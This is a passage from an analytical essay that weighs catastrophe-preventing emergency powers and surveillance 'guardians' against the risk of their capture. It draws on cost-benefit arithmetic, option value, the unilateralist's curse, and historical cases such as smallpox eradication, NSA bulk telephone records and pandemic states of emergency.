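Weighing the two risks means comparing the expected harm that the override prevents with the sum of the expected harm from a captured institution and the burdens that the override places on people whatever happens.

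Weighing the two risks of a narrow measure such as DNA screening is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 0.1 percent chance of someone using purchased DNA to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and that screening removes a tenth of that chance. Screening then saves an average of 10,000 lives a year. A company can't become a tyrant by checking orders, so *q* is close to zero. The government only has to decide whether delaying research would do more harm than 10,000 deaths a year.

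But *q* may be large for a worldwide guardian with its own police. Bryan Caplan guesses 0.1 percent for a world that keeps all its countries and 25 percent for a world with one government, which would make *q* nearly 25 percentage points. If *L* and *M* are equal, a world government would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least that many percentage points to be worth having.

*q* should include only the added chance of capture, since a country without a guardian can also become a tyranny. Bostrom suggests that frightened governments might build a worse surveillance system after an attack than they would have built calmly beforehand. If so, *q* could be small or even negative. The share *r* could also be negative if surveillance drove more people to attempt mass murder than it stopped.

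Arguments about the enormous stakes of extinction often leave out *M*. If extinction would deprive humanity of everything it might ever achieve, a permanent tyranny could take away most of that too. Raising *L* to astronomical size therefore makes *c* negligible but also raises *M*. The decision then depends mainly on whether *r* × *p* is larger than *q*, rather than on the size of the stakes.

### How long the danger and the guardian last

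Time matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that a danger lasts ten years, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. An override that halves the yearly chance cuts this to 4.9 percent. Suppose also that the guardian has a 0.1 percent chance of capture each year, that capture would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, and that the losses the override is sure to cause are small enough to ignore.

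| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Added chance of capture | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Override, guardian dissolved after ten years | 4.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Override, guardian lasts a century | 4.9% | 9.5% | 14.4% |

Adding the two chances slightly overstates the total, because they can overlap, but it doesn't change the ranking. The same guardian, facing the same danger, is worth having if it dissolves on time but not if it stays for a century, and the break-even point is about fifty years. After the first ten years the guardian has nothing left to prevent, but a faction can still capture it.

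A legislature cannot be sure that a guardian will dissolve on schedule. If a guardian that misses its deadline would last a century, the override is worthwhile as long as the chance of its dissolving on time is above about 57 percent. The early Roman dictators would have easily met that threshold. But the chance probably falls as the guardian's powers grow, because a stronger guardian can more easily ignore its deadline.

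The verdict on the guardian also depends on assuming that *L* equals *M*, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about it. Someone who thinks extinction is more than about twice as bad as permanent tyranny would accept even the hundred-year guardian, which removes 4.7 points of extinction risk and adds 9.5 points of tyranny risk.

The result changes again if the danger never ends, because we should then compare yearly rates. In the example, the override removes half a percentage point of danger each year and adds a tenth of a point, so the average wait until one disaster or the other rises from 100 years to about 167. This favors a permanent guardian, but the chance of avoiding both disasters for a thousand years is still only about one in 400. Halving a permanent danger gives people more time to find a real defense, but the extra time helps only if they are still free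 to look for one.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting has value when people expect to learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed this value, now known as *option value* or *quasi-option value*, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates their result with two periods. A landowner can develop the land in either period but can never undo the development, and by the second period everyone knows how much the untouched land is worth.

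Suppose, for illustration, that a forest would be worth 120 as farmland. Left alone, it is worth 200 if it contains a valuable drug and 20 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Its average value is 110, so an owner who had to decide today would clear it. An owner who can wait for a survey will keep the forest if the drug is there and clear it if not, which is worth 160 on average. Being able to choose after the survey is therefore worth 40. In general, if *F* is the uncertain value of the forest and *D* the value of the farmland, the option value is

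E[max(*F*, *D*)] − max(E[*F*], E[*D*]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always ignore it and choose as before. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting, or nothing that would change the decision. Even when it is positive, it may not be worth the wait. If the owner lost harvests worth more than 40 in the meantime, clearing the forest today would be better.

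Opponents of a strong guardian can argue for waiting, because the world can create one later but may be unable to get rid of it afterward. Supporters can answer that extinction would end all choices, so anyone who wants to keep choices open should want to prevent extinction first.

Climate policy has the same structure. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, notes that people often want to postpone cutting emissions until the science improves, because the money can't be recovered once it is spent. But the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. Any calculation of whether to wait has to include both risks.

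What people can learn by waiting also depends on the danger. In a few more years, they would know whether home DNA synthesis is becoming cheap and whether regulators abuse the narrow powers they already have. That is a good reason to start with narrow powers. But if the first sign of a black ball would be the catastrophe itself, people learn nothing useful by waiting.

An override that actually ends keeps both options open, since people survive the danger and can then govern themselves differently. Bostrom's proposal to build a surveillance system and leave it switched off would also create an option, the ability to respond within days. Fisher points out that a postponable investment resembles a call option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. Like a call option, the surveillance system would cost money, but its main drawback would be the added chance that someone turns it on for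 another purpose.

There is little evidence about how large option values usually are. The OECD cites work by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified saving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to other countries. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and the price they put on giving up the chance to learn more for a year was over 75 percent of their average willingness to pay for the cleanup. We can infer little about civilization-scale risks from either case, but together they show that option value can range from a small correction to most of the estimated value.

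### Why precaution does not decide it

Some people would skip the calculation and apply the *precautionary principle*. In its mild form, uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a possible harm, which few people on either side would dispute. Its strongest form requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all." Because strict regulation and doing nothing each create risks, a rule against creating risks forbids both.

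People can invoke precaution to argue for or against creating a guardian to prevent catastrophe, depending on which risk they want to avoid and which they will accept. Someone who fears engineered viruses can demand universal surveillance as a precaution, while someone who fears tyranny can demand, also as a precaution, that nobody build it.

The irreversibility of a harm does not settle the matter either. Every loss is irreversible in some sense because time moves in one direction, as Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility*. He distinguishes two more useful meanings: the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the loss of something distinctive or even unique. A free constitution might be irreplaceable to the people who grew up under it, even if their descendants could in principle write another. Option value leaves this out unless *M* already includes it, just as it leaves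 out what is irreplaceable about the people a virus would kill unless *L* includes it.

### False alarms across a whole population

A guardian would certainly burden innocent people, and their number can be estimated with the same arithmetic as for DNA screening. If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, software that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. That is ten times the hundred that Bostrom thought a frightened public would accept jailing. In a world of eight billion, the software would flag about eight million innocent people.

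Those figures are for a single check. If the software checked everyone once a day, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of error each time, an innocent person would have about a 31 percent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. But the errors would probably not be independent. A hobby chemist might trigger the alarm every week and most people never, which would concentrate the burden on people with unusual habits.

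Requiring a second, independent check with the same false-alarm rate would reduce the number to about one innocent person per plotter, but it would also give plotters another chance to escape. If each check missed 10 percent of them, 19 percent would escape.

The amount of suspicion that justifies stopping someone depends on how bad the two errors are. Let *a* be the harm of stopping an innocent person and *b* the harm of missing a plotter. The police minimize expected harm if they stop anyone whose chance of being a plotter is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). If missing a plotter is ten million times worse, that threshold is about one in ten million. A person picked at random already has a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter, so on this calculation the police should stop everyone, even without evidence.

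That conclusion is weak because it treats *a* as constant. Being stopped by the police once is a nuisance, but if they stop everyone every day, people change how they live and whom they talk to, so the total harm grows faster than the number of stops. A guardian that counted only the minutes each stop took would badly underestimate *c*.

### Who has to agree

The trade-off between the two errors also depends on how an institution arranges its decision-makers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares *hierarchies*, in which a project needs approval at every level, with *polyarchies*, in which one approval is enough, even after a rejection elsewhere. A national licensing board with several levels resembles a hierarchy, while a world of independent laboratories and funders resembles a polyarchy.

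Suppose each screener passes 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, and the screeners make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two screeners must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two screeners may approve | 96% | 36% |
| Two of three screeners must approve | 90% | 10% |

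Letting either screener approve, instead of requiring both, lets through another 32 percent of the good projects and another 32 percent of the bad ones. Because these shares are equal, the looser rule is better exactly when the average project would do more good than harm if nobody screened it. Suppose 999 of 1,000 projects each do one unit of good. The looser rule is better if the remaining project does 100 units of harm, but the stricter rule is better if it does 10,000. Defenders of free invention usually have cases like the first in mind, while Bostrom has cases like the second in mind.

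Adding more levels of screening stops more bad projects, but the share of good projects that pass also falls quickly. If five screeners must all approve, 0.03 percent of bad projects pass, but only 33 percent of good ones do. The rejected projects would include some vaccines and other defenses against the dangers that justified the screening.

A committee can make fewer errors of both kinds than a single screener, as the majority of three does in the example. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation uses resources. A committee deciding about ordinary drugs might use a simple majority. One deciding about experiments that could kill everyone should require more agreement, because letting 10 percent of those through would be disastrous.

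Requiring two screeners to approve a project doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. If each screener passes 20 percent of bad projects, requiring both approvals lets through only 4 percent when their errors are independent, but still 20 percent when they always reach the same verdict. The scientists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion shared a wrong assumption about lithium, so a second reviewer from the same group would probably not have caught it.

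### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy can go wrong even if everyone in it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

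In their model, each actor estimates the value of a project with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. As with the hundred laboratories that might each misjudge a fatal experiment, the chance that at least one of *n* actors wrongly goes ahead, if each errs independently with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If twenty actors each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 64 percent. No one in the model is selfish or reckless. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and the more actors there are, the more mistaken that actor is likely to be. This resembles the *winner's curse* at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize. A real case may be Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the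 rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests three remedies and does not conclude that anyone needs a guardian. The actors can share their evidence. Each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and act only if it still looked good. Or they can hold a majority vote and respect the result, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

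These remedies are much less intrusive than surveillance, but they rely on people who care about the common good and will accept being outvoted, which excludes Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. They also don't always work between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists merely obey their own national laws, the country most willing to permit the research decides whether it happens.

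The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of twenty well-meaning officials can veto a project, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they will block 64 percent of the good ones. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has such a veto. An institution that tried to make itself safe by giving a veto to every party with a stake in its decisions would create the same problem.

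Creating a guardian could itself be a case of the unilateralist's curse. Several governments or companies might each become able to seize enough power to impose their protection on the world. Even if all of them were sincere, the one that acted would probably be the one that most overestimated its fitness for the role.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, takes up their concession that history may not support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.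 They also say that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so a bias toward acting alone could have been useful then but not now.

The historical record is a better guide to ordinary inventions than to fatal ones, because if someone acting alone had ended civilization, nobody would be left to record it. History can show that unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, which is a good reason to keep any override narrow, but it cannot rule out a future catastrophe that would outweigh all the earlier cases.

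### An applied case: nuclear weapons under one authority

In *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority*, the philosopher Cheneval (2024) makes this kind of comparison for his proposal that states hand all their nuclear warheads, weapons research and weapons-grade enrichment to a single international body. His model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority after the Second World War so that neither country could easily arm itself against the other.

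Cheneval argues against leaving things as they are because repeated risks add up. Someone with a 5 percent chance of being hit by a car at each street crossing would more likely than not be hit within fourteen crossings, and nuclear crises and false alarms also recur. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was a mistake, but each new warning is another chance for someone to guess wrong. Cheneval thinks a person can reasonably keep crossing streets because a lifetime contains only so many crossings, but humanity might last tens of thousands of years, and a nuclear war could kill a large part of it.

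Cheneval rejects the complete abolition of nuclear weapons because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them, and because they might one day be needed to deflect an asteroid. The authority he proposes would keep its warheads disarmed and in storage, arm them only for tests in outer space, and submit to inspection by an independent body. It would have no other powers. Cheneval opposes a world government, and he expects the states that set up the authority to check it.

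He considers two new risks. The first risk is that the authority might abuse its nuclear monopoly, with no other nuclear power left to deter it. He answers that the authority would be more accountable than today's nuclear states and could not launch stored warheads quickly. The second risk is that the great powers might fight large conventional wars again without nuclear deterrence. He concludes that the total risk would still fall in the long run, but he gives no probabilities.

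Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent now and would be 0.1 percent under the authority Cheneval proposes. Over a century, the authority would reduce the risk from about 39 percent to 9.5 percent. If it also had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of abusing its monopoly, the net reduction would be about 20 percentage points. Cheneval accepts that a series of conventional wars among great powers could be as bad as one nuclear war, so with these numbers his plan lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about 20 points to the chance of such wars.

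He answers that the plan would build trust, as the coal and steel community did, so the world need not return to the conditions before 1914. This is the weakest part of the argument. He concedes that the plan would leave conventional weapons with the states, whereas the European plan was meant to make war between France and Germany materially impossible. States would also be most likely to agree to the plan when they already trusted one another, and the authority would then have less danger to remove.

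Cheneval also lets the risk of the present system build up over thousands of years, but not the risk of abuse by the authority, which builds up too. His plan does have one great advantage over Bostrom's Panopticon. Its *q* should be much lower, because an authority with stored warheads and no police would find it much harder to rule anyone.

### What the sum leaves out

Under the inequality, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, but many people think that violations of rights cannot be outweighed in this way. If torturing an innocent person would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, the expected gain would be a thousand lives, and the inequality would justify the torture. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture even in an emergency. A defender of the calculation could assign torture a very high cost, but a large enough *L* would outweigh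 any finite cost.

A total also doesn't show how harm is distributed. It is the same whether a guardian's false alarms fall evenly on everyone or almost entirely on one religious minority. If a faction captures the guardian, people will face unequal danger because the faction will have particular enemies.

This also affects consent. Cheneval mentions a contractualist view of risk, on which traffic is acceptable because its danger can be justified to each person by what that person would lose if all traffic stopped. By this test, a guardian might be justifiable to someone who has always been safe from the police but not to someone whose family fled a police state, even if both accept the same estimates of *p* and *q* for the world as a whole. A vote would reveal such differences, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three actors who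 could launch a project favor it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. People not yet born, who can't be consulted, would bear much of the loss from either extinction or a permanent tyranny.

The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose an override would halve the danger, and experts put *p* anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent and *q* anywhere between 0.1 and 25 percent. If *L* and *M* are equal and we ignore *c*, the benefit could be anywhere from one five-hundredth of the harm to fifty times the harm. Averaging the experts' guesses would give a single figure but wouldn't make the answer more reliable.

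The calculation is still useful for working backward. Supporters of a permanent guardian can say how low *q* would have to be for the guardian to be worth having, and what evidence suggests that it is that low. Opponents can say how high *p* would have to be, and what evidence suggests that it is lower. Their answers would at least show which assumption they disagree about. The source of the estimates also matters, because officials who want to keep emergency powers have a reason to exaggerate *p*, and secrecy may prevent anyone else from checking.

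The probability *q* is easier to estimate than *p*. No record exists of how often new technologies destroy civilizations, so estimates of *p* rest mostly on theory and imagination. But governments have held emergency powers many times, and historians can count how often they abused those powers or refused to give them up. Those governments were weaker than the guardian Bostrom describes, so their record is only a rough guide to *q*.

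## What the record of guardians and emergency powers shows

Governments have declared hundreds of states of emergency in recent decades, and researchers have counted how many broke the law or coincided with the decline of a democracy. The disasters that such powers prevented are much harder to count, and the evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases, such as the eradication of smallpox.

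### Emergencies and democratic decline

A state of emergency usually moves power from the legislature and the courts to the executive. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney measured erosion with ratings that V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, collects from more than 3,000 country experts. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their Good Authority summary of an earlier version of the work, explains the method. The ratings showed 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The two political scientists matched these with two lists of declared emergencies and adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality.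 Of the democracies whose significant decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent collapsed.

The earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent for the same years and the same number of countries. The gap between 59 and 75 percent suggests that the estimate depends on details of the data or the statistical model. The ratings are also judgments, and an expert who knows that a government has declared an emergency may rate it lower partly for that reason.

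Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in any year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent. The extra 1.5 points would be fifteen times the 0.1 percent yearly chance of capture in the earlier hypothetical. But erosion is much less severe than permanent capture, and some democracies recover from it.

### Symptom or cause

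A state of emergency can be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline, and statistics like these cannot easily separate the two. An emergency can enable a leader to dismantle a democracy. But a leader who was already dismantling it may declare an emergency to gain more power, and a war or an economic collapse may cause both the emergency and the decline. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Such a crisis can damage a democracy even without emergency powers. Hungary's rapid turn toward autocracy began in 2010, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes, ten years before its government declared an emergency over Covid.

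If reverse causation explains most of the correlation, emergency powers are less dangerous to healthy democracies than they appear from the 75 percent figure. But it would also mean that the leaders most eager for exceptional powers are often the most likely to abuse them, which is a problem for anyone designing a guardian. Turkey was already becoming less democratic when a coup attempt failed in 2016. President Erdoğan's government then used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000. Erdoğan had his ambitions before the emergency decrees, but the decrees made it easier for him to act on them.

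### What emergency constitutions do

Natural disasters offer a cleaner comparison, since a government cannot choose when an earthquake strikes. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies on the misuse of government powers*, compared how countries with different provisions coped with disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

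Even if the timing of earthquakes is random, countries with a history of disorder or weak public services may have written stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, and they would probably lose more people in an earthquake anyway. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that giving the executive more power saves lives.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali assembled a dataset of 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones, and emergencies declared over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those over natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, breaches were also more common during recessions and where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. The main weakness of this approach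 is that it misses abuses the constitution allows, including those a government has made legal by rewriting the constitution.

The pandemic reversed part of the pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Stricter rules might explain the result for democracies, but not the higher risk under permissive provisions. An unlawful emergency does not necessarily damage democracy, though. Lewkowicz and colleagues, whose work appears in the review *COVID-19 and democracy*, found that democracies with a strong rule of law were less likely to backslide during the pandemic.

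*Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* presents evidence that governments increase repression more after terrorist attacks when the constitution gives them more discretion in an emergency. But the essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracies more through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics than through emergency powers. If so, limits on declaring emergencies would not prevent much of the harm, because a permanent surveillance agency can operate without a declaration.

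### Whether breaking the limits saved lives

The most detailed data on how governments used their pandemic powers also come from V-Dem. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. Research assistants answered fifteen questions about each country from official, nongovernmental and press sources. The study grouped the answers into seven types of violation and combined them in an index from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Its standards came mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the index in effect measures whether governments kept to the legal limits on emergency powers. Only fourteen countries had no recorded violations.

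| Violation | Countries, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature's oversight | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breach of a right that states may never suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abuse in enforcement | 6 |

Edgell and colleagues then compared the violations with Covid deaths, adjusting for health spending, the age of the population and how democratic each country was beforehand. They found no significant relationship between the overall index and reported deaths. Higher deaths in one quarter did not predict more violations in the next, which counts against the idea that the worst-hit countries simply reacted more harshly. Restrictions on the media were associated with fewer reported deaths, and the researchers suspect that censorship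 helped governments hide deaths. But these restrictions were also associated with fewer excess deaths, which are harder to hide, so concealment may not be the whole explanation.

The data cover less than a year, and failing to find a relationship does not prove there is none. More importantly, Edgell and colleagues counted a lockdown or school closure as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Their results are therefore compatible with ordinary lockdowns having saved many lives. They are evidence against the narrower claim that officials must ignore legal limits to save lives.

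### Which Covid powers governments gave back

Most governments reduced their emergency powers. As many as 93 countries had declared a state of emergency in March 2020, but an average of 51 emergencies were in force after July 1 that year, according to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022). *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that the average score on the V-Dem index fell from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

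These figures fit poorly with a strong version of the *ratchet effect*, the theory that governments expand their powers in a crisis and never fully return them. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* compares the process to a mechanical ratchet, which turns only one way. But V-Dem's data end in June 2021, when many countries still had measures without an end date. A weaker version of the theory, in which governments keep a few powers after giving up most of them, could also still be true.

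Courts enforced some of the limits. In April 2020, Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had illegally dissolved parliament, and the country's violation score later fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Judges in El Salvador ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times, but he defied them and in May 2021 organized a purge of the judges involved. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* points out that judicial control also had a drawback, because some courts forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

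In *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect*, La Placa (2025) reports that most parliaments and courts have since recovered their oversight, and examines Hungary, Tunisia and Turkey as exceptions. Hungary's government could decide for itself when its emergency ended. In January 2021 it ended one "state of danger" and declared another the same day. In May 2022 it declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine before ending the one over Covid, and it kept extending its power to rule by decree for four more years.

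That power ended on May 14, 2026, a month after voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*). But Parliament passed an ordinary law to keep some of the decrees' provisions, including limits on fuel prices (Europa Press, *Hungría levanta el estado de emergencia vigente desde la crisis del coronavirus*). In September, the government of Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, also extended a separate migration emergency, in place since 2016, until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it do not exist.

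Bruce Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed, might have ended Orbán's within five months. Orbán's coalition won 135 of 199 seats in 2022, or 68 percent, just short of the 70 percent required at the third vote. But two-thirds of the seats were enough to amend the constitution, so the coalition could have abolished the escalator first.

Tunisia's constitution let a constitutional court rule on whether a state of exception should continue, but nobody had set up the court. In July 2021, President Kaïs Saïed cited the constitution's emergency article to dismiss the government and suspend parliament, and he later rewrote the constitution.

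### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign is the strongest candidate for a program that overrode individual choices and prevented deaths on the scale of a catastrophe.

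The campaign relied increasingly on finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. One hidden case could restart an epidemic, so a refusal endangered other people, as Justice Harlan had argued in *Jacobson*. India reported about 188,000 cases in 1974 and had its last in 1975. In these final years, some vaccinators used force. A 1995 article by the historian Paul Greenough on intimidation and coercion in the South Asian campaign describes teams in Bangladesh that chased villagers and pulled women and children out from under beds. In one Indian village, a team broke into a house at night and vaccinated a family whose head objected on religious grounds.

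Nobody ran the smallpox campaign without coercion in comparable districts, so it is hard to know how much of its success depended on force. Most people accepted vaccination willingly, and health workers offered rewards for reporting cases. Greenough argues that the coercion caused resentment, which may have hurt later vaccination drives. A defender of the raids can reply that a few more months of smallpox would have killed people who had never refused vaccination.

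The campaign's powers stayed limited. The WHO had no police and needed each government's permission to work in its territory. Officials could also tell when the job was done because cases stopped, and countries then ended routine vaccination.

### Bulk telephone records

American surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 is a less favorable example. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the content. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reported that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

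The board found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He had sent money to a Somali armed group and was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the program lacked a sound legal basis and should end.

Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, replied that a preventive program should be judged over a longer period, since it may prove its worth only once in many years. That is a fair point about rare attacks, but by that reasoning almost no program could ever be shown to fail. A different surveillance program did better. In July 2014 the board reported that collecting messages from chosen foreign targets abroad had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases. The difference suggests that choosing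 targets may matter more than the quantity of data, although the two programs also collected different kinds of information.

The telephone program had the kind of time limit that many writers recommend, but the limit achieved little while the public did not know the program existed. A secret court had to renew the program about every 90 days, and did so more than thirty times from 2006. The judges heard only from the government, and none of them wrote an opinion explaining the program's legal basis until 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked its existence. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

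### Disasters that guardians caused

The Chinese Communist Party, like Lenin's, claimed that its special knowledge of history entitled it to rule. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and put many of them to work making steel. Local officials reported false harvest figures to please their superiors, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao removed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet.

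The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. They found that during the famine, death rates were higher in rural regions that produced more food per person, a pattern that drought alone would not explain. The government had set grain quotas in advance, with higher quotas for productive regions, and could not adjust them in time when harvests fell. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study relies on historical statistics from a government that was misreporting its harvests.

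The economist Amartya Sen claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that a free press tells the government when people are starving, and elections give it a reason to respond. China had neither in 1959, during the Great Leap famine. The political scientist Olivier Rubin and other critics point to hunger in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Sen's defenders can answer that these were small famines or imperfect democracies, but the more cases they exclude this way, the closer the claim comes to being true by definition. The critics' cases do not undermine the more modest claim that democracies are much less likely to let millions starve, and no democracy has had a famine comparable to China's.

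Democracies can still overlook less dramatic deaths. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze found that India's death rate in the 1980s was higher than China's by about 5 per 1,000 people. In a population of 781 million, that meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year. Every eight years, India therefore lost more people to ordinary poverty and illness than the roughly 30 million they thought China's famine had killed.

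Guardians have also broken the rules they were supposed to enforce. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and became one of the treaty's three official keepers. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who moved to the United States in 1992, it produced smallpox by the ton. Such a weapon had become more dangerous because the eradication campaign had led countries to stop vaccinating.

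In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped the victims and reported in *Science* (1994) that on a single day most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted that the military was responsible.

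This history supports both sides. It shows that a government can exploit the trust that comes with guarding a ban. But the convention gave nobody the power to inspect laboratories, so supporters of stronger institutions can argue that the guardian was too weak. Inspectors independent of every government would have made the program harder to hide, but they might have needed access to the world's most dangerous laboratories, and they would have needed oversight themselves.

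France tested nuclear weapons in French Polynesia from 1966 to 1996 to build an arsenal that would protect France. Van Buuren argues in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that secrecy made it easier for the tests to poison thousands of civilians with radiation. The government declassified many of the records only in 2013. Using them, the physicist Sébastien Philippe and colleagues estimated that about 110,000 people, most of the population at the time, could have received more radiation than France's threshold for compensation. The number who fell ill because of it may be much smaller. A 2023 study of thyroid cancer led by the epidemiologist Florent de Vathaire attributed only about 2 percent of cases to the tests. However many fell ill, officials hid the risk from the islanders, who had little say in whether France built the arsenal.

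### One officer's judgment

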